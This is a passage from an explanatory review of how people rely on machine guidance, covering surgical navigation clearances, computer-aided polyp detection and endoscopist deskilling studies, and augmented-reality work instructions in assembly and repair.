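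The 2023 summary lists manual editing of the anatomical labels and a three-dimensional display of the path to the target among the software enhancements. It does not mention machine learning, although Acclarent was already selling the machine-learning functions two years earlier. Biosense Webster, the applicant, compared the tracked positions with those of a precise robot, tested the software's functions, ran electrical safety checks and simulated a complete procedure. None of these tests, as the summary describes them, measured how often the software labels an artery correctly. The FDA accepted that the company needed no clinical data.

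A device without a suitable predecessor can take another route, called de novo, in which the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on an older product. Eydis (2026), in *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*, reports that Smith+Nephew's TESSA took this route in 2026. TESSA uses AI to build a model of the patient's joint from a scan and overlays it on the live video during keyhole surgery. The FDA thus treated that AI overlay as something new, whereas TruDi's path display was listed in the 2023 file as an enhancement.

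According to Reuters, a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the figure for all devices under similar rules. Early recalls would be expected if manufacturers discover problems in hospitals that patient trials would have found first. But a recall of an AI-enabled device need not involve its AI, as TruDi's suction instruments show, and some devices were recalled several times.

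Reuters also reported that the FDA lost about 15 of the 40 scientists in its main AI review unit in early 2025. TruDi's clearances came earlier, so the losses can't have affected them, but the agency now has fewer people to test similar products. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department said the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other.

### How to tell whether the surgeons relied on it too much

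An injury that follows a wrong display involves overreliance only if the surgeon could have checked the display. This is harder to judge in balloon sinuplasty, because the balloon and its guidewire can pass into a sinus, out of the endoscope's view. If nothing available in the room would have revealed the error, the surgeon was misinformed, and more vigilance would not have helped.

The most useful record would be a log of the displayed tip position throughout the operation, compared with the true position. The system can save screenshots and video clips and produce a system report, but positions recorded by a faulty tracker can't be used to check that tracker's accuracy. The true position has to come from another source, such as endoscope video with matching time stamps or a scan after the operation that shows where the instrument broke through. Investigators would also need the software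 version and the instrument's lot number, to compare with the recalls, and a record of whether the labels and the path were switched on. If both were off, the learned functions could hardly have guided the surgeon, although the update that added them might still have affected the tracking.

Evidence about the surgeon's behaviour is scarcer. Video might show him touching a known landmark to test the navigator's accuracy, as the FDA advised in 2017, or pausing when the endoscope picture and the marker disagreed. An operation note might record an X-ray or another independent check. If he followed the on-screen path past bone that should have warned him, that would be a commission error. If he checked a landmark, found the navigator accurate and the error appeared only later, the case would be much weaker evidence of overreliance.

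The first patient's lawyer claims that the surgeon had no idea he was near the artery. If so, the surgeon may have relied too heavily on the navigator, or he may have become disoriented while its marker was correct. His records might make clear which happened, but the protective order keeps them from the public.

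## Polyp detection boxes and the skill that remains without them

Endoscopists record whether they found a precancerous growth in each colonoscopy, and many hospitals use these records to track detection rates. Researchers can therefore compare the same doctors' rates before they had computer guidance, while they used it, and on days when they worked without it. Hospitals keep no similar record of how accurately sinus surgeons navigate.

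### A search by hand and eye

The endoscopist pushes the camera tube through the large bowel to the cecum, the pouch at the far end, and does most of the searching for polyps while pulling it back out. One hand works the wheels that bend the tip while the other pushes, pulls and twists the tube. The endoscopist also washes away residue, looks behind folds and removes polyps, all while watching live video on a monitor. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy*, tracked endoscopists' eyes in 42 live examinations. Inspection on the way out took about seven minutes on average.

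Endoscopists miss some polyps because the camera never points at them. Others appear on the screen, but the endoscopist doesn't look at them, or looks and takes them for normal tissue. *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, an eye-tracking study, calls these last two mistakes gaze errors and cognitive errors.

Computer-aided detection (CADe) is machine-learning software that marks suspected polyps on the live image, usually with a box. It can reduce gaze errors and cognitive errors, but it can't mark a polyp behind a fold that the camera never passed, and current systems don't warn endoscopists that they are withdrawing the tube too fast. A screen without marks can therefore mean that the bowel is healthy, that the software missed a polyp, or that nobody inspected that stretch.

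The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR). An adenoma is a precancerous growth.

ADR = colonoscopies with at least one adenoma found ÷ all colonoscopies

In the adenoma detection rate (ADR), a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one, and a 2 mm adenoma counts the same as a 2 cm one. Patients whose endoscopists have a higher ADR are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer afterwards. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest this is because ADR reflects how thoroughly someone inspects the bowel. If so, the link may not hold when software raises ADR by pointing out tiny adenomas that were already on the screen, since the inspection is no more thorough.

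### Detection with the box switched on

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 44.7% with computer-aided detection (CADe) and 36.7% without it. Endoscopists also found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients with CADe, compared with 11.5% without it. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a 2026 analysis of 48 trials, compared the products. Olympus's ENDO-AID raised the ADR by 26% in relative terms, and Medtronic's GI Genius raised it by 15%.

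In every CADe trial that *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* reviewed, the participants knew whether the software was on. The reviewers were also concerned about the Hawthorne effect, in which people perform differently because they know researchers are watching.

Gains have been smaller or absent among skilled endoscopists. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised German trial, found no benefit for highly experienced endoscopists. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a small rise in adenoma detection rate (ADR) that could have been due to chance, and most of the extra adenomas found were tiny. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried GI Genius for three months and stopped using it. The unit's ADR was 40.1% with the system and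 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The largest study of routine practice did find a gain in the adenoma detection rate (ADR). *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected US veterans' hospitals and clinics that received GI Genius with 97 that had to wait. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with the device and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a net gain of about 4.9 percentage points. Endoscopists with a high initial ADR gained about as much as those with a low one.

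That study measured the effect of having the device in the room, because the researchers had no record of when endoscopists switched it on. They also had no data on polyp size. CADe did not increase detection of other kinds of lesion. The veterans' health system has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

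Daniel von Renteln and colleagues tried to remove the effect of being watched by running a concealed randomised trial in routine colonoscopy at several centres. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as triple-blind and cites a 2026 conference abstract, which is too short to show how well the concealment worked. It is also unclear whether CADe ultimately benefits patients. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it because the evidence on cancer and deaths was so uncertain.

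### Four Polish centres, before and after

All these comparisons treat examinations without CADe as a fixed baseline. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) asked whether the baseline itself had moved.

Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced ENDO-AID in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the date of an examination randomly determined whether the endoscopist used its polyp detection boxes. Budzyń's team compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, 16 gastroenterologists and three surgeons, had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience.

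Before CADe was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without the box, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients. If the two groups of patients were alike, the endoscopists missed adenomas in about 39 people whom they would have diagnosed a few months earlier.

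The other measures in Zhou's summary are less alarming. The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas per examination was 0.062 before and 0.063 after, and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. The loss seems to have been mostly in smaller growths, though there were too few advanced ones to rule out a sizeable decline.

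### Lost skill, busier clinics or different patients

The patient differences that Budzyń's team recorded don't explain the decline in the adenoma detection rate (ADR). Men have more adenomas than women, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the later ADR slightly. The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.73 for finding an adenoma after computer-aided detection (CADe) arrived, compared with before. Adjusting for sex, age and other factors lowered it to 0.69, a slightly larger decline.

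However, adjustment only corrects for recorded differences. Zhou notes that the published paper doesn't make clear whether later patients were assigned to the unaided group at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that a change over time or between seasons could also explain the result.

Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Tired or hurried endoscopists might well find fewer polyps. But 1,382 is the number of examinations in the study, with and without the box, and the increase may have come from the researchers including more of the clinics' patients. Hurried endoscopists pull the tube out faster, so withdrawal times would help test the workload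 explanation, but the study did not report them.

Osmani also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggests that the endoscopists may have changed their habits in a way that hurt their performance when the box was off. They might, for instance, have searched less hard. The result is the same for a patient examined without the box, but a habit should be quicker to correct than a lost ability.

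The examinations with the box partly test this idea. If the endoscopists had slackened only when the box was off, they should have done at least as well with it as they did before the software arrived. Judging by the average gain in trials of ENDO-AID, their ADR with the box should have been about 36%. Scimex's *AI assistance for colonoscopies linked to health professionals' skill loss* reports that it was 25.3% (186 of 734), lower than their earlier unaided rate.

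That result fits better with something that affected every examination, such as a heavier schedule, a change in the patients or a real loss of skill. A less skilled endoscopist would also do worse with the box, because the software can only mark what the camera shows. But CADe may have done little for such experienced endoscopists, as in the German trial. In that case, the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance, and slackening without the box remains possible.

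In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov wrote that the endoscopists might be waiting for the software's cues and no longer searching systematically. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "skill reallocation" in another letter, which shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. On this view, endoscopists who can count on the box spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they find. That would be sensible while the box is on, but some other part of their performance should then have improved, and the published Polish results show no such gain.

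Budzyń's team replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that better trials must establish whether the effect is real. They also argued that if CADe weakens unaided performance, the unaided groups in the earlier randomised trials may have done worse than normal, which would make CADe look better than it is.

The veterans' study allows a partial check of that last idea, because its control sites had not yet received the devices. After adjusting for the small decline at the control sites, ADR at the CADe sites rose by about 10% in relative terms, compared with 21% in the pooled trials. If the idea is right, the gain should be smaller when the comparison is with endoscopists who had no CADe, as it was here. But the gain could also be smaller because veterans' endoscopists sometimes left the device off, or because they started from an ADR of about 50% and had less room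 to improve.

### No decline in Japan or Norway

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed CADe in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers then matched patients with similar characteristics, which left 2,356 examinations in each group.

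To detect gradual changes, they used a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether someone is doing better or worse than expected. In a simple version, xᵢ is 1 if examination i finds an adenoma and 0 if it does not, and p is the expected rate:

Sₙ = (x₁ − p) + (x₂ − p) + … + (xₙ − p)

With an expected rate of 25%, each examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25, so the line rises while an endoscopist beats the expected rate and falls while they are below it. Endoscopists whose ADR was at least 25% before CADe was introduced improved their unaided detection over the three years, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

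Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that endoscopists could improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the software. Neither the Polish nor the Japanese study had a comparison group of endoscopists who never used CADe, so neither can separate the effect of the software from that of time.

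Pedersen's team studied 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics as they worked first without GI Genius, then with it, then without it again. The team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Four Polish centres | One Japanese centre | Three Norwegian clinics |
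| Unaided examinations | 795 before CADe, 648 after | 2,356 over three years | 1,753 before CADe, 1,521 after its removal |
| Did endoscopists still use CADe at other times? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measure | ADR | Running total of adenoma detection | Share with a polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Result without the box | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

The Norwegian researchers suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Their endoscopists had given up CADe, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. This difference could reconcile those two studies, but it can't explain the Japanese result, because the endoscopists there also alternated between rooms with and without CADe.

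The Norwegian result also does not rule out a loss of skill. Among the six experienced endoscopists, who most resemble the Polish group, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after CADe was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The Polish interval, from 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with the Norwegian one, so the studies could be measuring the same modest decline, or no decline.

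Henry and East raised a different concern based on the Japanese data. The endoscopists had found more serious lesions without CADe. The share of high-grade adenomas was 4.6% without it and 3.0% with it, and the share of invasive cancers was 1.8% without it and 0.7% with it. Henry and East suggested that the boxes might draw endoscopists' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones, much as contours had seemed to distract surgeons in Toronto from a screw.

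*Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team's response, reports 79 high-grade adenomas without CADe and 72 with it, in groups of equal size. The percentages fit those counts if they are shares of all lesions found, not of patients. CADe finds many more small growths, so serious ones become a smaller share even when their number hardly changes.

The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, with 31 found without CADe and 16 with it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 25. The Japanese team argues that these cancers, which averaged 20.6 mm across, were too large for the software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the matching did not capture. That is more likely than distraction, because an endoscopist who looked at a box for a second would probably still notice a 2 cm cancer.

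### Where endoscopists look

Boxes could weaken unaided detection by changing how endoscopists search. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, had 21 people of varying experience watch 29 short colonoscopy videos twice, three weeks apart, once with boxes and once without. Seventeen videos contained a polyp, and the other 12 contained only false alarms. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and pressed a button when they saw a polyp.

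The software marked polyps after a median of 1.16 seconds, but participants were no faster with its help (2.90 seconds) than without it (2.97 seconds). They found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way. With the boxes, they mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often, in a median of six cases instead of four. Both novices and experienced staff made more of these commission errors.

Their eyes also travelled about 6% less over all the videos and 11% less in those without a polyp. Both sides of the Polish dispute cite this result. Troya's team presumes that people kept their gaze more focused while they waited for a box to appear. However, the participants were not steering a camera or caring for a patient, and the shorter eye movements could equally mean a more efficient search.

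Other evidence suggests that a narrower gaze does matter. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review, reports that endoscopists who look more at the edges of the screen tend to find more polyps. That could just be a habit of good endoscopists, but a randomised trial suggests that looking at the edges itself helps. GI & Hepatology News' *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a system that tracked endoscopists' eyes and guided them towards the outer parts of the picture. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with guidance and 39.2% without it, in about the same inspection time. The endoscopists knew which group they were in, which may have inflated the difference. Still, the result suggests that software can widen a search as well as narrow it, depending on where it directs people's attention.

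None of these studies tracked endoscopists' gaze after CADe was removed, so they cannot show whether it has a lasting effect on how endoscopists search. Someone who searches narrowly while the box is on may return to a wide search when it is off.

### False alarms

Folds, bubbles and leftover stool can all trigger a box. In the live examinations that Luo and colleagues recorded, the software marked all 60 appearances of a real lesion, but it also drew 817 false boxes, or 2.77 a minute. False boxes outnumbered true ones by about 14 to 1, so an endoscopist with well-calibrated trust would doubt any single box.

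The false boxes still attracted the eye. In 65.2% of cases, the endoscopist's gaze moved towards the box within half a second, and it typically took 1.1 seconds to move on, although the box was on screen for only about a quarter of a second. These glances took up roughly 3% of the inspection time. Some would have happened anyway, because the eyes are always moving, and the live recordings included no comparison without boxes. The nine endoscopists had each done at least 5,000 colonoscopies, so long experience did not stop them from looking at the false boxes.

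Published rates for other systems range from about 1.2 to 3.3 false boxes a minute. These figures are only a rough guide because researchers count false boxes differently, and some ignore any box that lasts less than half a second. A system can produce fewer false alarms without missing more polyps. One study found that Deep-GI detected 99.4% of lesions with 1.55 false boxes a minute, while Fujifilm's CAD EYE detected 85.0% with 2.87.

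False boxes seem to distract endoscopists more often than they lead to unnecessary treatment. In the veterans' study, endoscopists removed harmless tissue about as often with CADe as without it, which suggests that they usually recognised a false alarm before acting on it. In a survey of 124 of them, almost 78% said they liked using the system, but half thought it produced too many false alarms, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

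### Delegation and career stage

Reliance on the box also varies from one endoscopist to another. After von Renteln's trial, Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used CADe, and none said they relied on it alone to find polyps.

Early-career endoscopists relied on the software most. They often checked every box, including those around tiny growths that may not have mattered, and valued the software as a second observer. Mid-career endoscopists did their own search and used the boxes as a backup, having learned to ignore the false ones. Most late-career endoscopists found the alerts distracting, doubted that they revealed anything important, and stopped using the system. Several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved.

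The researchers picked the 13 interviewees for their range of experience, so the interviews cannot show how common each pattern is. Barkun's team also attributes the late-career group's difficulty partly to reduced mental flexibility with age, which the interviews did not measure. A simpler explanation is that experienced endoscopists have less to gain from CADe. In Norway, the inexperienced group found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations with CADe, compared with 31.9% without it, while the experienced group did no better with it. The veterans' study contradicts this explanation, because CADe helped endoscopists there about equally regardless of experience.

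The interviews are hard to reconcile with the view that the Polish study shows deskilling. Its endoscopists averaged 28 years' experience, so by Barkun's account they should have been among the least likely to depend on the box. Perhaps they did not, and their ADR fell for another reason. But the Canadian veterans could switch off a system they disliked, while in Poland the trial determined who worked with it, and enforced use may change habits that voluntary use does not.

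There is much less evidence on younger endoscopists, who rely on the box more. The seven inexperienced endoscopists in the Norwegian study showed no loss after CADe, but three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and all seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. A trainee who learns with the box from the first day, like a fitter who learns a job from AR instructions, may never develop the unaided skill. A before-and-after comparison can't detect this because the trainee has no earlier period of unaided work to compare against.

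## Step-by-step instructions in assembly, repair and emergencies

Researchers can test whether beginners learn less with guidance by teaching one group a new job with it and another without it, then having both groups work without instructions. They have done this mostly with assembly work, in factories and laboratories. These experiments measure time and mistakes rather than injuries, because a badly fitted part may do no harm until long after it leaves the factory.

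### What the instructions decide for the worker

AR work instructions repeat a short cycle in which the system recognises the part or the state of the work, shows the next step and waits for confirmation that the worker has done it. *Visualizing a Digital Twin for Operators in High-Mix Low-Volume Manufacturing* (Van den Bergh and Alonso Luis, 2025) describes a headset version for factories that make many products in small numbers. An arrow points to the next action until the worker has the component in view. A green outline marks the part to pick up, and a moving outline shows where it goes. The software tracks progress by the position of the worker's hands and checks the result from camera images. If it finds an error, it draws a thicker, red outline.

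Simpler systems leave out parts of the cycle. Some show only text and wait for the worker to tap a button. Markus, Daling and colleagues write in *Error Communication in Manual Assembly Through a Projection-Based Assistance System* that projected instructions have lacked a way to check quality during the work.

With a paper manual, the worker must find the page, match the drawing to the object, pick the part, work out which way round it goes and judge whether the result is right. The full AR cycle takes over all of these decisions, along with the order of the steps and when to move on. The worker still does the handwork and any checking they choose to do.

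Six experienced operators tried the headset version, with a researcher secretly standing in for the AI. The researchers had told the operators that the system might miss a finished step, and that they should then advance to the next one manually. Some still hesitated to do so. With six participants, this is only a hint that workers may let the system decide when a step is finished, even after a warning.

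### Speed and mistakes

*Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays* (Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso, 2025) reports an experiment at a training centre in Zaragoza, Spain, in which apprentices in the car trade repaired a damaged windscreen for the first time. Eleven read the steps on a small display in a pair of smart glasses, and 12 read the same steps on a smartphone. Four weeks later, they repeated the job with the same device on a new windscreen. An expert scored each repair out of 25.

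| | First attempt | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the headset | 49.4 minutes | 34.9 minutes |
| Time with the smartphone | 47.9 minutes | 40.1 minutes |
| Quality with the headset | 19.2 | 16.6 |
| Quality with the smartphone | 15.9 | 19.3 |

On the first attempt, the headset group did better repairs than the smartphone group in about the same time. On the second, the headset group was faster, but the smartphone group's repairs scored higher on average. That difference in scores could be due to chance (p = 0.129).

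Gürerk and colleagues suspect that the headset users worked faster at the expense of care. In the second round, each extra minute was associated with about 0.6 more quality points among headset users, while time made no difference among smartphone users. This evidence is weak because the association was significant only at the 10% level. The expert who scored the repairs also knew who had used which device, having handed them out.

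The glasses showed a few lines of text at a time. They did not recognise objects or align the text with the surroundings, so they would not count as AR under the strict definition by Azuma and colleagues. Users were probably faster because they could see the text without reaching for a phone.

Results were much worse in aircraft wiring, which technicians still assemble by hand from drawings and lists. *Augmented Reality for Manual Manufacturing Operations* (Massa, Farese and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 engineering students and professors on a simulated wiring task. Seven wore a Meta Quest 3, a headset that shows the room through cameras, and seven used paper. The headset group took 383 seconds on average and the paper group 142. Every headset user was slower than every paper user, and each group made three errors. Headset users complained of a poor camera picture and poor calibration for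 movements within 30 cm, where the wiring is done. They still rated their system more highly than the paper group rated its drawings.

Massa and colleagues also cite Boeing, which recorded a 33% cut in wiring time with HoloLens headsets. Both results could be right, since a headset can save little searching on a task that takes two minutes with paper, and many of the volunteers had never done assembly work.

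An average over a whole job can hide the steps where guidance helps. In *Using an Industry-ready AR HMD on a Real Maintenance Task*, Pringle, Campbell and colleagues compared a helmet display with a tablet manual as engineering students serviced a wind-turbine motor. Several of the investigators worked for the helmet's maker, DAQRI. Among the 32 students in the analysis, the helmet group made a third fewer errors but was no faster. The helmet helped most with measuring a thin air gap, where beginners can easily choose the wrong gap or the wrong tool. It didn't help with some other steps and slowed a few down.

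On four of the eleven steps, the manual did not match what a technician has to do. For example, it called for a hook wrench to adjust the motor shaft, which is adjusted with bolts on top. The AR version came from the same manual, so the experimenter had to help both groups aloud. Without that help, a student wearing the helmet might have seen a clear three-dimensional animation of the wrong action, and following it would have been a commission error.

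Guidance can also make people less accurate even when every instruction is right. In *Enhancing User Performance and Human Factors through Visual Guidance*, Pietschmann, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people wearing HoloLens 2 headsets to build a Lego car in 63 steps as fast as they could. One group saw only pictures on a virtual screen. Two others also saw arrows and holograms marking each brick and its place, and for one of these groups the arrows and holograms disappeared when a hand came within 10 cm. Visual guidance cut the building time by 31% but led to significantly more mistakes.

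Only the group with the disappearing graphics was significantly faster than the group with pictures, which suggests that graphics covering the bricks had cancelled much of the benefit. The extra mistakes are harder to explain. Perhaps comparing each brick with a picture led people to check their work as they went, and the holograms removed the need for that comparison.

Guidance did not make people both faster and more accurate in any of these four experiments. The samples are small, and only the apprentices did the job more than once, but the results give a company little reason to expect both benefits.

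### Faster with the glasses, slower without them

Sprovieri warned manufacturers in the trade magazine article *Augmented Reality Can Impede Optimization of Production* (2022) that AR speeds up workers but leaves them less able to suggest improvements. The claim comes from an experiment that David Wuttke, Ankit Upadhyay and colleagues published as *Seeing the Bigger Picture?* (2022).

The study took place at a German company that was increasing production and already used both AR and paper instructions. According to *Employees with AR glasses work faster but do not fully internalize tasks*, a statement from Wuttke's university, TUM, 50 people learned two new tasks in making electronic devices. Half wore smart glasses that directed each step, and half followed paper instructions. Both groups then repeated the tasks without instructions.

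Workers with the glasses took 43.8% less time than the paper group on the harder task and almost 15% less on the simple one. When both groups repeated the harder task unaided, those who had learned with the glasses took 23% longer, and the paper group kept improving faster. People normally get quicker each time they repeat a job. Enno Siemsen, one of the investigators, said in *What Workers Gain in Efficiency, They May Lose in Creativity* (Becker, 2022) that taking away the paper had little effect on this improvement, but that workers got worse when they lost the glasses.

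A made-up example shows how soon the loss could outweigh the gain. The paper group takes 10 minutes for the first assembly and the AR group takes 5.6. When both then work unaided, the paper group takes 8 minutes and the AR group takes 9.8. The AR group saves 4.4 minutes on the first assembly but loses 1.8 on each later one, so it falls behind overall on the third unaided assembly. Workers who kept using the glasses would avoid this loss, but they would depend on the glasses for as long as they did the job.

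Wuttke and colleagues conclude that workers come to rely on the device without fully taking in the task. Shorter practice may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap, since the AR group finished the first assembly in a little over half the time and so spent much less time handling the parts before the test. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the glasses. The result is the same for a company either way, but if shorter practice is the cause, a few more rounds might be enough to fix it.

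The workers also suggested improvements to the production process, and company experts rated the paper group's suggestions significantly more useful. Becker makes the stronger claim that only the paper group submitted meaningful ideas. Siemsen thinks that following AR steps requires so little thought that workers don't build a mental model of the task.

Sprovieri's headline goes somewhat further than the evidence. The experiment measured the quality of people's ideas soon after they learned a job, but did not track whether the factory's processes improved more slowly. Siemsen says it would be wrong to read the study as advice against AR, and suggests that a team could start on paper and move to AR later. Wuttke suggests software that asks workers questions, or instructions with deliberate imperfections that make them think. Using deliberate imperfections would need great care in safety-critical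 work, where a flaw could end up in the product.

### What people remember a week later

Büttner, Prilla and Röcker (2020), in *Augmented Reality Training for Industrial Assembly Work*, gave their learners more practice. The learners built a pneumatic model from 24 parts in a set order, with instruction from a trainer, a paper manual or a projector above the workbench. The projector lit up the box that held the next part, played a video of the step, marked the part's place on the base plate and showed a red warning after a mistake. Everyone trained on two consecutive days and took a final test a week after the first session.

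People taught by a trainer learned faster than those using the projector and remembered the assembly more accurately after 24 hours. A week after the first session, the method no longer made a difference. A test of 24 people across three methods could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the result fits the idea that extra practice can close the gap that Wuttke's team found. Learners using the projector could also reduce the guidance gradually, switching off the video, then the lit boxes, and finally everything except the error warnings, whereas Wuttke's workers lost all of their guidance at once.

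*Applied Knowledge and Augmented Reality* reports that, in a realistic production scenario, people who had learned the process with AR completed it significantly faster than people who had learned it from paper. AR training therefore doesn't always leave workers slower, and the amount of practice and the design of the instructions probably matter a good deal.

The projector's clearest benefit was its immediate feedback, which Büttner and colleagues found prevented people from systematically learning the task wrong. A learner who misreads a paper manual can repeat the same mistake in every round until it becomes fluent. The researchers excluded three participants from their analysis for not having learned the task correctly. These were presumably paper learners, since the trainer and the projector both corrected mistakes at once. If so, the finding that paper works as well after a week applies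 only to people who had read the manual correctly.

The feedback was also more reliable than a factory could count on. The team's hand-tracking software had given false alarms when someone picked up several parts together, so in this experiment a human assistant watched and triggered the warnings. If a real system wrongly accepted a misplaced part, the learner would learn the mistake and have less reason to doubt it than with paper instructions.

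Skilled workers can lose time to instructions they don't need. Büttner and colleagues summarise a long-term field study by Funk and colleagues (2017), who projected instructions at the workplaces of untrained and expert workers. The instructions helped untrained workers while they were learning, but experts worked more slowly with them and felt more mental strain. Untrained workers had the same problems if the projections continued after they had learned the job. Late-career endoscopists in Canada had a similar complaint about polyp alerts.

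Part of the reason may be that experts don't work in the prescribed order. One operator who tried Van den Bergh and Alonso Luis's system ignored the sequence and still produced a good assembly. The researchers recommend guidance that appears when workers need it and lets them depart from the procedure. That is sensible where the order doesn't matter, but in some jobs the order is a safety measure, and the software would have to distinguish between the two cases.

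There is little evidence from months of ordinary use. *Industrial Augmented Reality* describes a 14-month evaluation of two maintenance systems with three companies, but it mainly offers lessons from the pitfalls of putting the systems into service.

### Drawing styles and misplaced parts

AR can also help a worker inspect a finished assembly by drawing each part where it should be. Van den Bergh and Alonso Luis cite a 2024 comparison by Fortuna and colleagues in which outlines worked best overall, but semi-transparent shapes were better for finding parts that were the wrong way round.

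The shape of the parts may explain this. If a bracket sits too far to the left, a gap opens between its edge and the outline. But a square bracket turned by 90 degrees still fills the outline exactly, and only its holes are in the wrong place. A semi-transparent model also shows the holes. Inspectors might therefore do best with outlines for most parts and semi-transparent models for parts that fit in more than one direction.

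Either style works only if the overlay's error is smaller than the fault the inspector is looking for. If the overlay is off by even one degree, a correctly fitted bracket at arm's length will look misplaced. The inspector then needs a ruler or a second reference point to tell whether the part or the overlay is misplaced.

Outlines have a less consistent record for showing people what to do. Jasche and colleagues (2021), whom Van den Bergh and Alonso Luis also cite, found that people setting up a complex machine did worse with simplified outlines than with solid models, though adding videos made up for it. The six operators did better with outlines than with a menu of instructions alone. Without the outlines, some spaced components wrongly or put them in the wrong place. Some operators looked under the headset's glass for fine work, which avoids the overlay.

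### Hazards around a worker in a headset

Assembly experiments usually keep people at a bench, but a repair technician may have to climb through a ship or a plant. In *Analyzing the Impact of Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Displays on Workers' Safety*, Camacho-Fidalgo, Judkins and colleagues (2025) built a copy of a cargo ship's steering-gear room, with low hatches, pipes, a simulated hole and pictures of oil spills on the floor. Sixty people did inspection tasks there while a remote expert guided them over a video call, and sensors recorded when participants hit or stepped on a hazard.

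Three groups of twenty people each used a different device. The Trimble XR10 is a HoloLens 2 built into a hard hat, and it shows the call on virtual panels floating in the room. The RealWear Navigator 520 has a small screen below the right eye. The third group used a hands-free smartphone.

The XR10 group hit their heads on the storage-room hatch an average of 1.20 times each, compared with 0.25 for the Navigator group and zero for the smartphone group. The XR10 group also hit their feet and knees there more often. The devices did not differ significantly for pipes, spills, uneven ground or the hole.

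The panels were part of the problem, because XR10 users sometimes forgot to unpin one before leaving an area and had to go back through the hatch to fetch it. Sensors at the storage-room hatch registered about 50 crossings per person with the XR10 and 21 with the smartphone. The extra crossings gave XR10 users more chances to hit their heads, but they also hit their heads about three times as often per crossing as Navigator users. The headset's weight may have made it harder for them to judge the height of the opening. One participant said that the panel sometimes "blocked my vision when it did not track well".

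The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that people wearing headsets missed more hazards. Afterwards, the three groups were about equally good at identifying the hazards they had met, and none of the collision counts differed significantly between the Navigator and the smartphone. The safer conclusion is that one heavy headset with floating panels led to more blows to the head and knees. Inattentional blindness would not explain this well, since people apparently knew the hatches were there.

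The participants were also novices with half an hour of training, and the panels showed a video call and pictures rather than arrows on the equipment. An overlay on the equipment itself might hold their attention more strongly, or it might save them trips to fetch a panel.

### Checklists in an operating-room crisis

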